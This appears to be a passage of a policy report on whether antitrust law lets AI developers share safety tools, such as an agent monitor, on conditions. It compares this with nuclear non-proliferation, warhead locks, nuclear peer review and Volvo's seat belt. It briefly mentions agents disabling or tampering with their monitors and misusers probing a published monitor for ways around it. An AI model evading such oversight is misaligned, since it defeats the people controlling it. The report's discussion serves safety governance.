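Section 2 applies only if A has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. American courts rarely find such power in a company with less than half the market, so the market definition matters a lot. A might make 20 per cent of AI model sales but 80 per cent of agent monitor sales. Even an 80 per cent share would be weak evidence of monopoly power if B could build an adequate monitor in a few months.

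Market power also matters in tying, which means selling one product only to customers who take another. In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital near New Orleans required surgical patients to use anaesthetists from one firm, and an anaesthetist it had turned away sued. He lost because 70 per cent of patients in the parish went to other hospitals, so this one couldn't force patients to use the firm. The Court kept a per se rule against tying by sellers that do have such power.

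Requiring B to follow a safety standard isn't tying, since B doesn't have to buy anything else. It could become tying if the only way for B to prove that it met the standard was to pay for A's testing service. A would then need a good technical reason why no other service would do.

### When rivals write the rules together

Courts are more suspicious when competitors decide together whom to supply. The American Gas Association's members included gas companies and makers of gas burners. Radiant Burners, a maker of gas heaters that competed with some of them, alleged that the association had twice refused its burner a seal of approval, that the tests weren't objective, and that the gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the suit proceed without deciding whether the burner was safe. The Court held that the alleged conduct, if proven, was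 a group boycott, and that it didn't matter that Radiant Burners was too small for its failure to affect the wider economy.

The Court later limited the per se rule for boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it held that a buying group's decision to expel a member wasn't automatically illegal unless the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. If three small developers with ordinary monitors agreed to supply only certified companies, a court would probably analyze the agreement fully under the rule of reason. It might condemn the same agreement without that analysis if the three largest developers made it and nobody else offered a usable monitor.

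*CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes antitrust experts who think the Project Glasswing coalition "risks violating Section 1". But the public terms look more like separate contracts with Anthropic than a joint decision to exclude anyone, so a boycott claim would be hard to prove.

### How a safety code ruined Hydrolevel

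*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel to a boiler when the water falls too low, which can make the boiler overheat or explode. The society (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required the cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge.

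McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cutoffs for decades. In the 1960s Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other McDonnell & Miller executives met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. They planned a letter to ASME asking whether a cutoff could have a time delay. James and Hardin helped draft it, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

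ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as the procedure required. He wrote the reply himself and treated it as an unofficial communication, so he didn't have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, signed by a staff member. It warned that a time delay would leave no positive assurance that the water wouldn't fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

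In 1972 a former customer told Hydrolevel about the letter, and Hydrolevel asked ASME for a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME replied that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but James helped draft a passage of the reply that still cast doubt on them. Hydrolevel kept losing sales. In 1974 the Wall Street Journal reported on James's two roles, and a Senate hearing followed. Hydrolevel sued in 1975 and eventually went out of business. McDonnell & Miller's owner and Hardin's employer settled, and a jury found ASME liable.

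The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability six to three. ASME argued that it had gained nothing and hadn't approved of what the men did. The majority answered that customers believed the letter because it appeared to come from ASME, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse.

Something similar could happen with monitors. Suppose a standards body requires a developer to shut down any agent that tampers with its monitor, and B's system waits ten seconds to rule out a false alarm. An employee of A who sits on the committee could arrange a letter from the body saying that shutdown must be immediate, and A's sales staff could show it to B's customers. The body could reduce this risk by publishing every question and answer, having the whole committee vote on each answer, and excluding anyone whose employer would benefit.

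Voting has its own dangers, as *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) illustrates. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt. It was considering whether to approve plastic tubing, a competitor to steel tubing, for electrical wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. The companies had technically followed the association's rules.

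The law protects companies that lobby a government, even if they want to harm a rival. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, claimed this protection because governments routinely adopted the code. The Court refused, since the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if the process stops members with such interests from biasing the standards.

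Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying research joint ventures and standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason. They can also limit damages to the actual loss by notifying the government. Under a 2004 amendment, a standards body needs open and balanced procedures and an appeals process to qualify, so SAFA might not qualify if only its three founders could vote. Even if SAFA qualified, the amendment protects the standards body and not the companies taking part.

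### European rules on standards and access

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is unlikely to restrict competition if it meets four conditions. Anyone affected must be free to take part in writing it, the procedure must be transparent, nobody may be obliged to comply, and companies must have access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

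If several developers agree to supply monitors only to companies that follow their standard, they make compliance partly compulsory and lose this safe harbour, which requires compliance to be voluntary. The agreement could still be legal, but the developers would have to assess its effects on competition themselves. The guidelines also allow a small group to begin work on a standard in some cases, for example if it does so for a limited time and lets competitors take part at the major stages.

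FRAND terms guard against the owner of an essential technology raising its price once an industry can no longer avoid using it. The guidelines suggest, among other methods, comparing the price before companies committed to the standard with the price afterwards. For A's monitor, this would mean comparing what A asked for when B could still have chosen another monitor with what A asks for now.

European law is also stricter with a dominant company that acts alone. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists unfair trading conditions as a possible abuse, so B could challenge harsh terms directly. In *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that Google's refusal to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto could be an abuse even if the app could survive without it, because Google had built the platform for other companies'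 apps. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. The ruling might help B if A had designed its monitor for outside developers from the start, but less if A had built it only for its own agents.

### Security, incident reports and release limits

A can almost certainly require B to keep the monitor secure, because that protects what A is sharing and leaves B free to compete. A court would become suspicious if A insisted on reading B's source code, banned competing monitors, or required B to store the monitor on A's servers when others were equally safe. Whether A had market power would matter a great deal in such a case.

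A court would probably assess a demand for incident reports under the rule of reason, since A needs to know when its monitor fails. A report on how an agent disabled the monitor last month is fairly safe, but it could cause trouble if it also named the customer, gave the launch date of B's next model or described that model's abilities. Felstead warns that sharing sensitive information can soften competition even without a formal agreement, and that access to unreleased models may let a rival infer commercial plans.

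A and B could reduce the risk by letting only safety staff read the reports, or by having an independent body remove commercial details first. The answer would change if they also agreed to keep incidents from their customers. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Court condemned an agreement among dentists to withhold X-rays from insurers, although the dentists said they were protecting patients from bad treatment decisions.

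Limits on B's model releases are the most legally risky demand, because two competitors would be agreeing that one of them will sell less. A would have to show that the limit is ancillary, meaning reasonably necessary to a legitimate deal. If the monitor can't read the logs of B's new agent, for example, A could reasonably ask B not to release that agent as a monitored product until A has updated the monitor. That reason wouldn't justify delaying B's image generator, or keeping B's agents off the market until A's own were ready.

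A broad limit may be unlawful even if it is well intentioned. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the transaction, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

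He also compares ways of organising a joint pause. If each developer decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause together risks being held illegal per se. Separate contracts with one auditor, as in the scheme that Alaga and Schuett describe, are easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still hold back another's models. A law requiring developers to stop would remove most of the legal risk.

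A might try to avoid making an agreement by publishing its criteria and supplying any developer that meets them, without asking for a promise. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a seller can usually announce in advance which customers it will refuse. But A would then have no contract to enforce, and if it asked for and received B's assurance that B would comply, a court could treat that as an agreement. Felstead finds the same difficulty in joint pauses, because the commitments and checks that make a pause credible are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

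### The subscribers' lawsuit

The legal risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies called on the government to support a slowdown.

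The subscribers object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They will therefore have to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain more than parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy. Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a commitment, particularly if nobody promised to delay a particular model. Private messages about release dates would be much stronger evidence. The subscribers would also need to show that a slowdown happened and harmed them.

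Even a weak case can frighten companies because the potential damages are so large. Suppose 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year. The total loss would be $480 million. The court would triple that to $1.44 billion and could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount.

In his September essay, Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he didn't think the government needed to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

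Both men could be right about different activities. Companies face little legal risk in comparing ways to catch a misbehaving agent, but more in agreeing on when to release the next model.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It would allow companies to share information or assistance to reduce six kinds of risk, including theft by a hostile state, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The Act defines assistance to include software, so A's monitor would qualify. Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they first sent written notice to the Justice Department.

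Under the bill, a company must prove that it acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. A recipient must use what it gets for security and have internal controls against other uses, so a narrow condition on how B handles the monitor would help B qualify. The government could still get an injunction if it showed that the companies' actions were likely to increase the overall risk.

The bill says that the exemption for sharing doesn't permit boycotts, monopolisation or dividing markets. It probably wouldn't protect suppliers that jointly refused to help a developer that rejected their standard. However, these exclusions don't apply to the separate exemption for delays. A supplier could try to use that exemption to defend a contract limiting a developer's releases, and the developer's customers might never find out, because the notice to the Justice Department would be confidential.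 The supplier would still have to prove that it wasn't also trying to win those customers. Congress could make this clearer by extending the exclusions to delays and requiring companies to publish a summary of each notice.

The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and House members introduced a companion bill the same day. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Bloomberg report also cites an unnamed person who said the Banks-Schiff bill had become part of the defence bill. Neither report shows that the exemption is law, so A and B should plan on the existing rules unless Congress enacts it.

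### Exemption or guidance?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could instead say publicly which kinds of safety work they consider lawful. Under general guidelines that they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024, they presumed that a collaboration between competitors was lawful if the participants had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. The leading AI developers would probably have failed both tests. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) was among those that requested clear safe harbours for AI safety.

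| | Guidance alone | Banks-Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Unlikely to sue over approved conduct, but can change their minds | Can't win over exempt conduct, unless it is likely to increase risk |
| Subscribers and competitors | Can still sue for triple damages | Can sue, but a company that proves it qualifies has a defence |
| State antitrust law | Still applies in full | Exemption covers it where it is consistent with federal law |
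| Joint delays | Agencies can say when they would apply the rule of reason | Exempt after notice, if the purpose is security |

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the main case for legislation. Agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and a formal opinion can take months. In 2014 the agencies announced that competition law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress had to pass an exemption in 2015 to reassure companies. The article's writers work on such proposals, and their institute advised on the Banks-Schiff bill.

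Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. His testimony is better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty, though it still comes from the industry. However, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

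Opponents fear that large developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect themselves. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

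Some antitrust specialists support guidance. For *The Prompt*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts what new guidelines on cooperation between competitors should address. Several began by calling for the return of safe harbours, and the answers also touched on AI collaborations. Ferguson might accept guidance too, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

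Agency guidance is probably enough for most of what A wants to do with its monitor. Sharing the monitor, keeping it secure and exchanging reports of its failures are likely to be lawful already, so clear guidance would mainly reassure lawyers, and it would not weaken customers' right to sue. Developers would need legislation for joint limits on releases, because the legal risk is serious and private plaintiffs could sue despite the guidance. A law that set the limits itself would be safer than one that let competitors choose them, because A could then point to a public rule instead of asking B to accept A's own.

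## Safety know-how supplied on conditions in other industries

AI developers have little experience trading safety tools for promises, but governments and companies in other fields have shared safety know-how with customers and rivals since the 1950s. Nuclear powers offered reactors to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The United States helped nuclear-armed rivals keep their weapons under control. American nuclear plants inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and Volvo let every carmaker use its seat belt design for free.

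| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Locks and security for weapons | INPO | Volvo's seat belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient got | Civil reactors, fuel and training | An idea (Soviet Union); equipment and expert help (Russia) | Reviews by experts from other plants; reports of failures elsewhere | Use of the patent |
| What it had to do | Give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections | Nothing (Soviet Union); allow checks on the equipment (Russia) | Open the whole plant to review, lend staff and pay fees | Nothing |
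| Could it refuse? | Yes, at some cost | Yes | Hardly, because of insurance | Yes |
| Did the supplier follow the same rule? | No | Largely; it locked its own weapons | Yes; every member faces review | Yes; it fitted the belt itself |
| What followed | Few new nuclear powers, but civil help fed some weapons programmes | Cooperation with Moscow, little with China or Pakistan | A better safety record and very little public information | Belts spread, but many drivers ignored them until they faced fines |

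### Reactors in return for inspections

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and other suppliers then helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors, fuel and training. Recipients promised to use them peacefully, but early checks were patchy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, had to promote nuclear power and make sure that nobody used it to build bombs.

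The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned these separate deals into a general bargain. A country without nuclear weapons promises never to make or acquire them, and lets the IAEA check the nuclear material in its civil programme. In return, it keeps the right to nuclear power, and countries with the technology undertake to help. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Every member also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

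Suppliers can ask for more than the treaty requires. As New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains, US law forbids recipients to enrich, reprocess or pass on American-supplied material without US consent. Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for a bomb. American diplomats also press recipients to buy their fuel on the market instead of learning to make it. That request covers a country's whole nuclear industry, including parts the United States didn't supply, so it is close to a broad adoption condition.

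Countries could refuse the treaty's terms, as India, Israel and Pakistan did by never joining, and all three built nuclear weapons. A country that disliked one supplier's terms could try another, so after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters began to agree on common terms through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Private companies that agreed on common terms might face a boycott claim. Nuclear suppliers still differ despite the group's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) saw serious doubt about whether Russia or China gave enough priority to safety and security in dealing with client states.

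Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can point to how few countries have the bomb. According to Stafford and Trager, whose model of race leaders sharing discoveries draws on the treaty's bargain, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. They think civil assistance helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, though they accept that alliances kept other countries from wanting a bomb. Ukraine's reasons are hard to separate because, when it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, it received money and security assurances as well as reactor fuel.

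South Korea is a clearer example of a supplier using its leverage. In the 1970s it was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. But the Americans had also hinted that they might reconsider their military alliance with South Korea, a threat that a reactor seller could not normally make.

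Civil nuclear assistance has also made it easier for some countries to build bombs. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use both peacefully. It used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Critics reply that ordinary power reactors help much less than enrichment or reprocessing technology, and that governments already wanting a bomb have a reason to ask for civil assistance.

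Inspections also had gaps. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted regular visits, but inspectors went only to the sites it declared, and they discovered its large secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The bargain probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the promise of reactors seems to have worked best on governments that had other reasons not to build them.

The most persistent complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that its duties are unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The five recognized nuclear powers agree to negotiate disarmament, but with no deadline and no one to rule on whether they have complied, and they choose which of their civil sites to open to inspectors. India has long cited this inequality as a reason for not joining. The United States and Russia can answer that they have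 dismantled most of the warheads they held in the 1980s, but they still have thousands.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century even though the nuclear powers don't follow the rule they set for the countries they supply. This has made it harder for them to get stricter terms. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA drew up an agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline it. Brazil and Egypt have done so, and both complain that the nuclear powers haven't disarmed.

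### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons it kept in Europe. It had reason to want the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that destroyed both countries. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly for the benefit of Soviet listeners. The United States asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, but it is hard to know how much they owed to American hints.

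Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this episode with later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The United States helped Russia protect its warheads in the 1990s, but declined to share the locks with China that same decade and later with Pakistan. Ding argues that these decisions differed because some safety technologies are much harder to share than others. Hostility alone can't explain the difference, because the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous enemy in 1962 than China was thirty years later.

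The first locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that a competent engineer could design one after hearing the idea. Designers built later versions deep into the warhead, so that tampering would disable it. An American explaining how to install one would have to discuss how warheads work, which could give away US secrets or help the recipient build a better bomb. The recipient would also have to reveal a good deal about its own weapons. Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by working beside someone who has it, not from a manual alone. Sharing the later locks would therefore have needed long contact between specialists who trusted one another.

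American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992. The United States later supplied Russia with armoured blankets for warheads, stronger railway wagons and better storage containers, and had the right to check how Russia used them. Similar exchanges with China broke down around 1999, after only a few years, amid American accusations of spying. After 2001 Pakistan accepted helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but kept Americans away from its weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. One AI developer could have the same worry about running another's software inside its own systems.

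A government that trusts its locks may also take more risks with its weapons, such as handing them to more units in the field. This is another case of risk compensation, and it would have worried the United States more than a lock's effect on any single weapon.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, but warns that technical help could also advance Chinese AI capabilities. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to work together on incident reporting and risk management. It also says that experts need to know one another before their governments need their help. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts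 still met unofficially in July 2026.

### Why nuclear plants let their peers inspect them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise their own standards. INPO's directors later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry had treated compliance with regulations as the same thing as safety, according to an NRC transcript.

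The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives the fullest description of how INPO worked, having studied it as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO sent about 20 people to review each site every two years. A third were its own inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one review. They analysed the plant's data for two weeks and spent another two on site, where they watched how people worked together and how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to do only the minimum needed to tick each box.

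INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president revealed all the grades privately to the companies' chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

In return for INPO's reviews and warnings about failures elsewhere, a company had to open its whole plant, respond to every problem found, lend staff, and pay fees based on the number of reactors it owned. This combines a reciprocity condition with a broad adoption condition. Unlike in A's terms for B, every company was both supplier and recipient. The companies' chief executives sit on INPO's board, but they gave it authority to press any of them to change, which a description of INPO in the NRC's files calls unusual.

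GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, confirms that INPO has no legal authority over nuclear plants, so a company could in principle refuse to cooperate. But the companies insure their property, and the cost of replacing lost power, through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which requires them to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no company had ever left INPO, and one that tried would quickly have put its insurance at risk. NEIL also charged lower premiums to plants with the best INPO grades.

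INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was powerful partly because the NRC could close the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and INPO kept up the pressure when the owner's response fell short. The NRC then ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

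In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain why the companies accepted all this. Before 1979, each company had kept largely to itself. The accident convinced them that the public and the government would punish the whole industry for one company's mistake, so each had a stake in how the worst plant was run. Rees writes that they united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". INPO then gave them a shared idea of professional duty and an audience of peers whose opinion mattered to them. One chief executive said that at the annual meeting, the industry's leaders end up "focused on the poor performer".

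Shared fate only partly explains why nuclear power companies helped each other with safety. In 1979 most of them had a local monopoly on electricity, so a visiting engineer from another company couldn't take their customers. But the cooperation continued after many states opened their power markets to competition. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon manager who spent a week advising a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor, with his bosses' full support.

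The industry's safety record improved greatly. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC was also inspecting the plants and their owners were gaining experience. INPO's reviews didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic, has questioned whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial.

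INPO keeps its reports from the public. Its officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and push companies to defend themselves instead of aiming higher than the law requires. That argument is reasonable, but INPO's secrecy also led the regulator to publish less. Over two years, the NRC held back about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the plants, which left people living near them without the warnings. In February 1990, for example, the NRC dropped a notice about faulty settings on a type of relief valve after INPO had sent one out. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent its own.

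### The seat belt that anyone could copy

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a seat belt that holds the hips and chest and fastens with one hand. Volvo applied for a patent in 1958 and began fitting the belt as standard in 1959, at first only in Nordic countries. In a 2009 history, Volvo Cars writes that the company immediately made the patent available to all carmakers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to date the decision to about 1963, by which time every new Volvo had front belts. Volvo gave up licence fees and the chance to be the only company selling the belt, and it asked rivals for nothing in return.

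The patent rights Volvo gave away on its three-point seat belt may have been worth less than the story suggests. Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says that the office wasn't sure the belt qualified for a patent, because another three-point belt already existed. Many customers also distrusted belts, so keeping this one exclusive might not have sold many cars. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* says that over a million people are alive because the company waived its rights. That figure makes sense as an estimate of the lives saved by the belt, but it may overstate the effect of the waiver. Without the waiver, other carmakers might have paid for a licence, designed something similar, or waited for the patent to expire.

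Free use of the design put belts into cars, but it didn't make people wear them. DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office, gives the German dates:

- From January 1974, new cars had to have belts.
- In 1976, wearing one became compulsory, but there was no fine for refusing. About 60 per cent of people complied.
- In August 1984, Germany introduced a fine of 40 marks, and the rate rose above 90 per cent.

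Sweden needed less pressure to adopt seat belts at first, and by 1961 more than three-quarters of new cars there had them. But the German figures suggest that even a free, proven and simple device may need a law with a penalty before nearly everyone uses it. The White House Accord has no legal penalty, which puts it at about the stage German seat belt law had reached in 1976.

Volvo also shared evidence. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents and reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 per cent. According to Lemelson-MIT, the study helped inspire American rules for carmakers. A could similarly publish how often its monitor catches dangerous behaviour, since a regulator would need such figures before requiring monitors.

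### Fast copying and direct competition

A country that accepts a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier a regular chance to insist on inspections. B could copy A's monitor in an afternoon and keep it for good, so A would have similar leverage over B only if it hosted the monitor or kept improving it. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods and measure uranium, while nobody has an agreed way to measure dangerous AI research. The countries that received reactors also weren't trying to take over their suppliers' business.

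The nuclear weapon locks are a closer comparison for the work that follows once developer B has copied developer A's safety tool. A's engineers may need to study how B's agents behave before A's monitor works well on them, and B would be as reluctant to allow that as a government would be to discuss its warheads. But a lock doesn't improve a missile's performance, whereas a monitor that finds an agent's mistakes can help B build a more capable agent. A therefore has a commercial reason to withhold help that the Pentagon didn't have in 1962.

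INPO's members run similar machines at fixed sites, and a reviewer learns little that would help another plant win customers. AI developers, however, compete on the details a reviewer would need to see. Companies designing new kinds of reactor are in a similar position to AI developers, and INPO is finding them harder to bring in. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says these companies understandably want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them just so the two sides can talk. AI developers also have no equivalent of NEIL, an insurer that nearly every nuclear company needs and that requires peer review.

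Oil companies compete more directly than nuclear plants do, and the oil spill commission expected that concerns about trade secrets and antitrust law would make it harder to set up a drilling equivalent of INPO. It also warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied for it. An industry representative told the commission that those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

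After the BP spill in 2010, four of the largest oil companies committed $1 billion to a joint system for containing a leaking well. Any operator in the Gulf of Mexico could join or pay for access by contract. Smaller producers worried about the cost and whether they would get access, and many were interested in a cheaper, less powerful system from Helix, a contractor. B would probably have the same worries about depending on a monitor that its largest competitors controlled.

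Volvo's case looks closest to A's, because the recipients were direct competitors and could easily copy the belt. But a seat belt works just as well when everyone knows how it is made. People who want to misuse B's agents could study a published monitor for ways around it, so A would have to keep updating the monitor for years. Compliance is also harder to check. A police officer can see whether a driver is wearing a belt, but finding out whether B's staff act on the monitor's warnings requires access to B.
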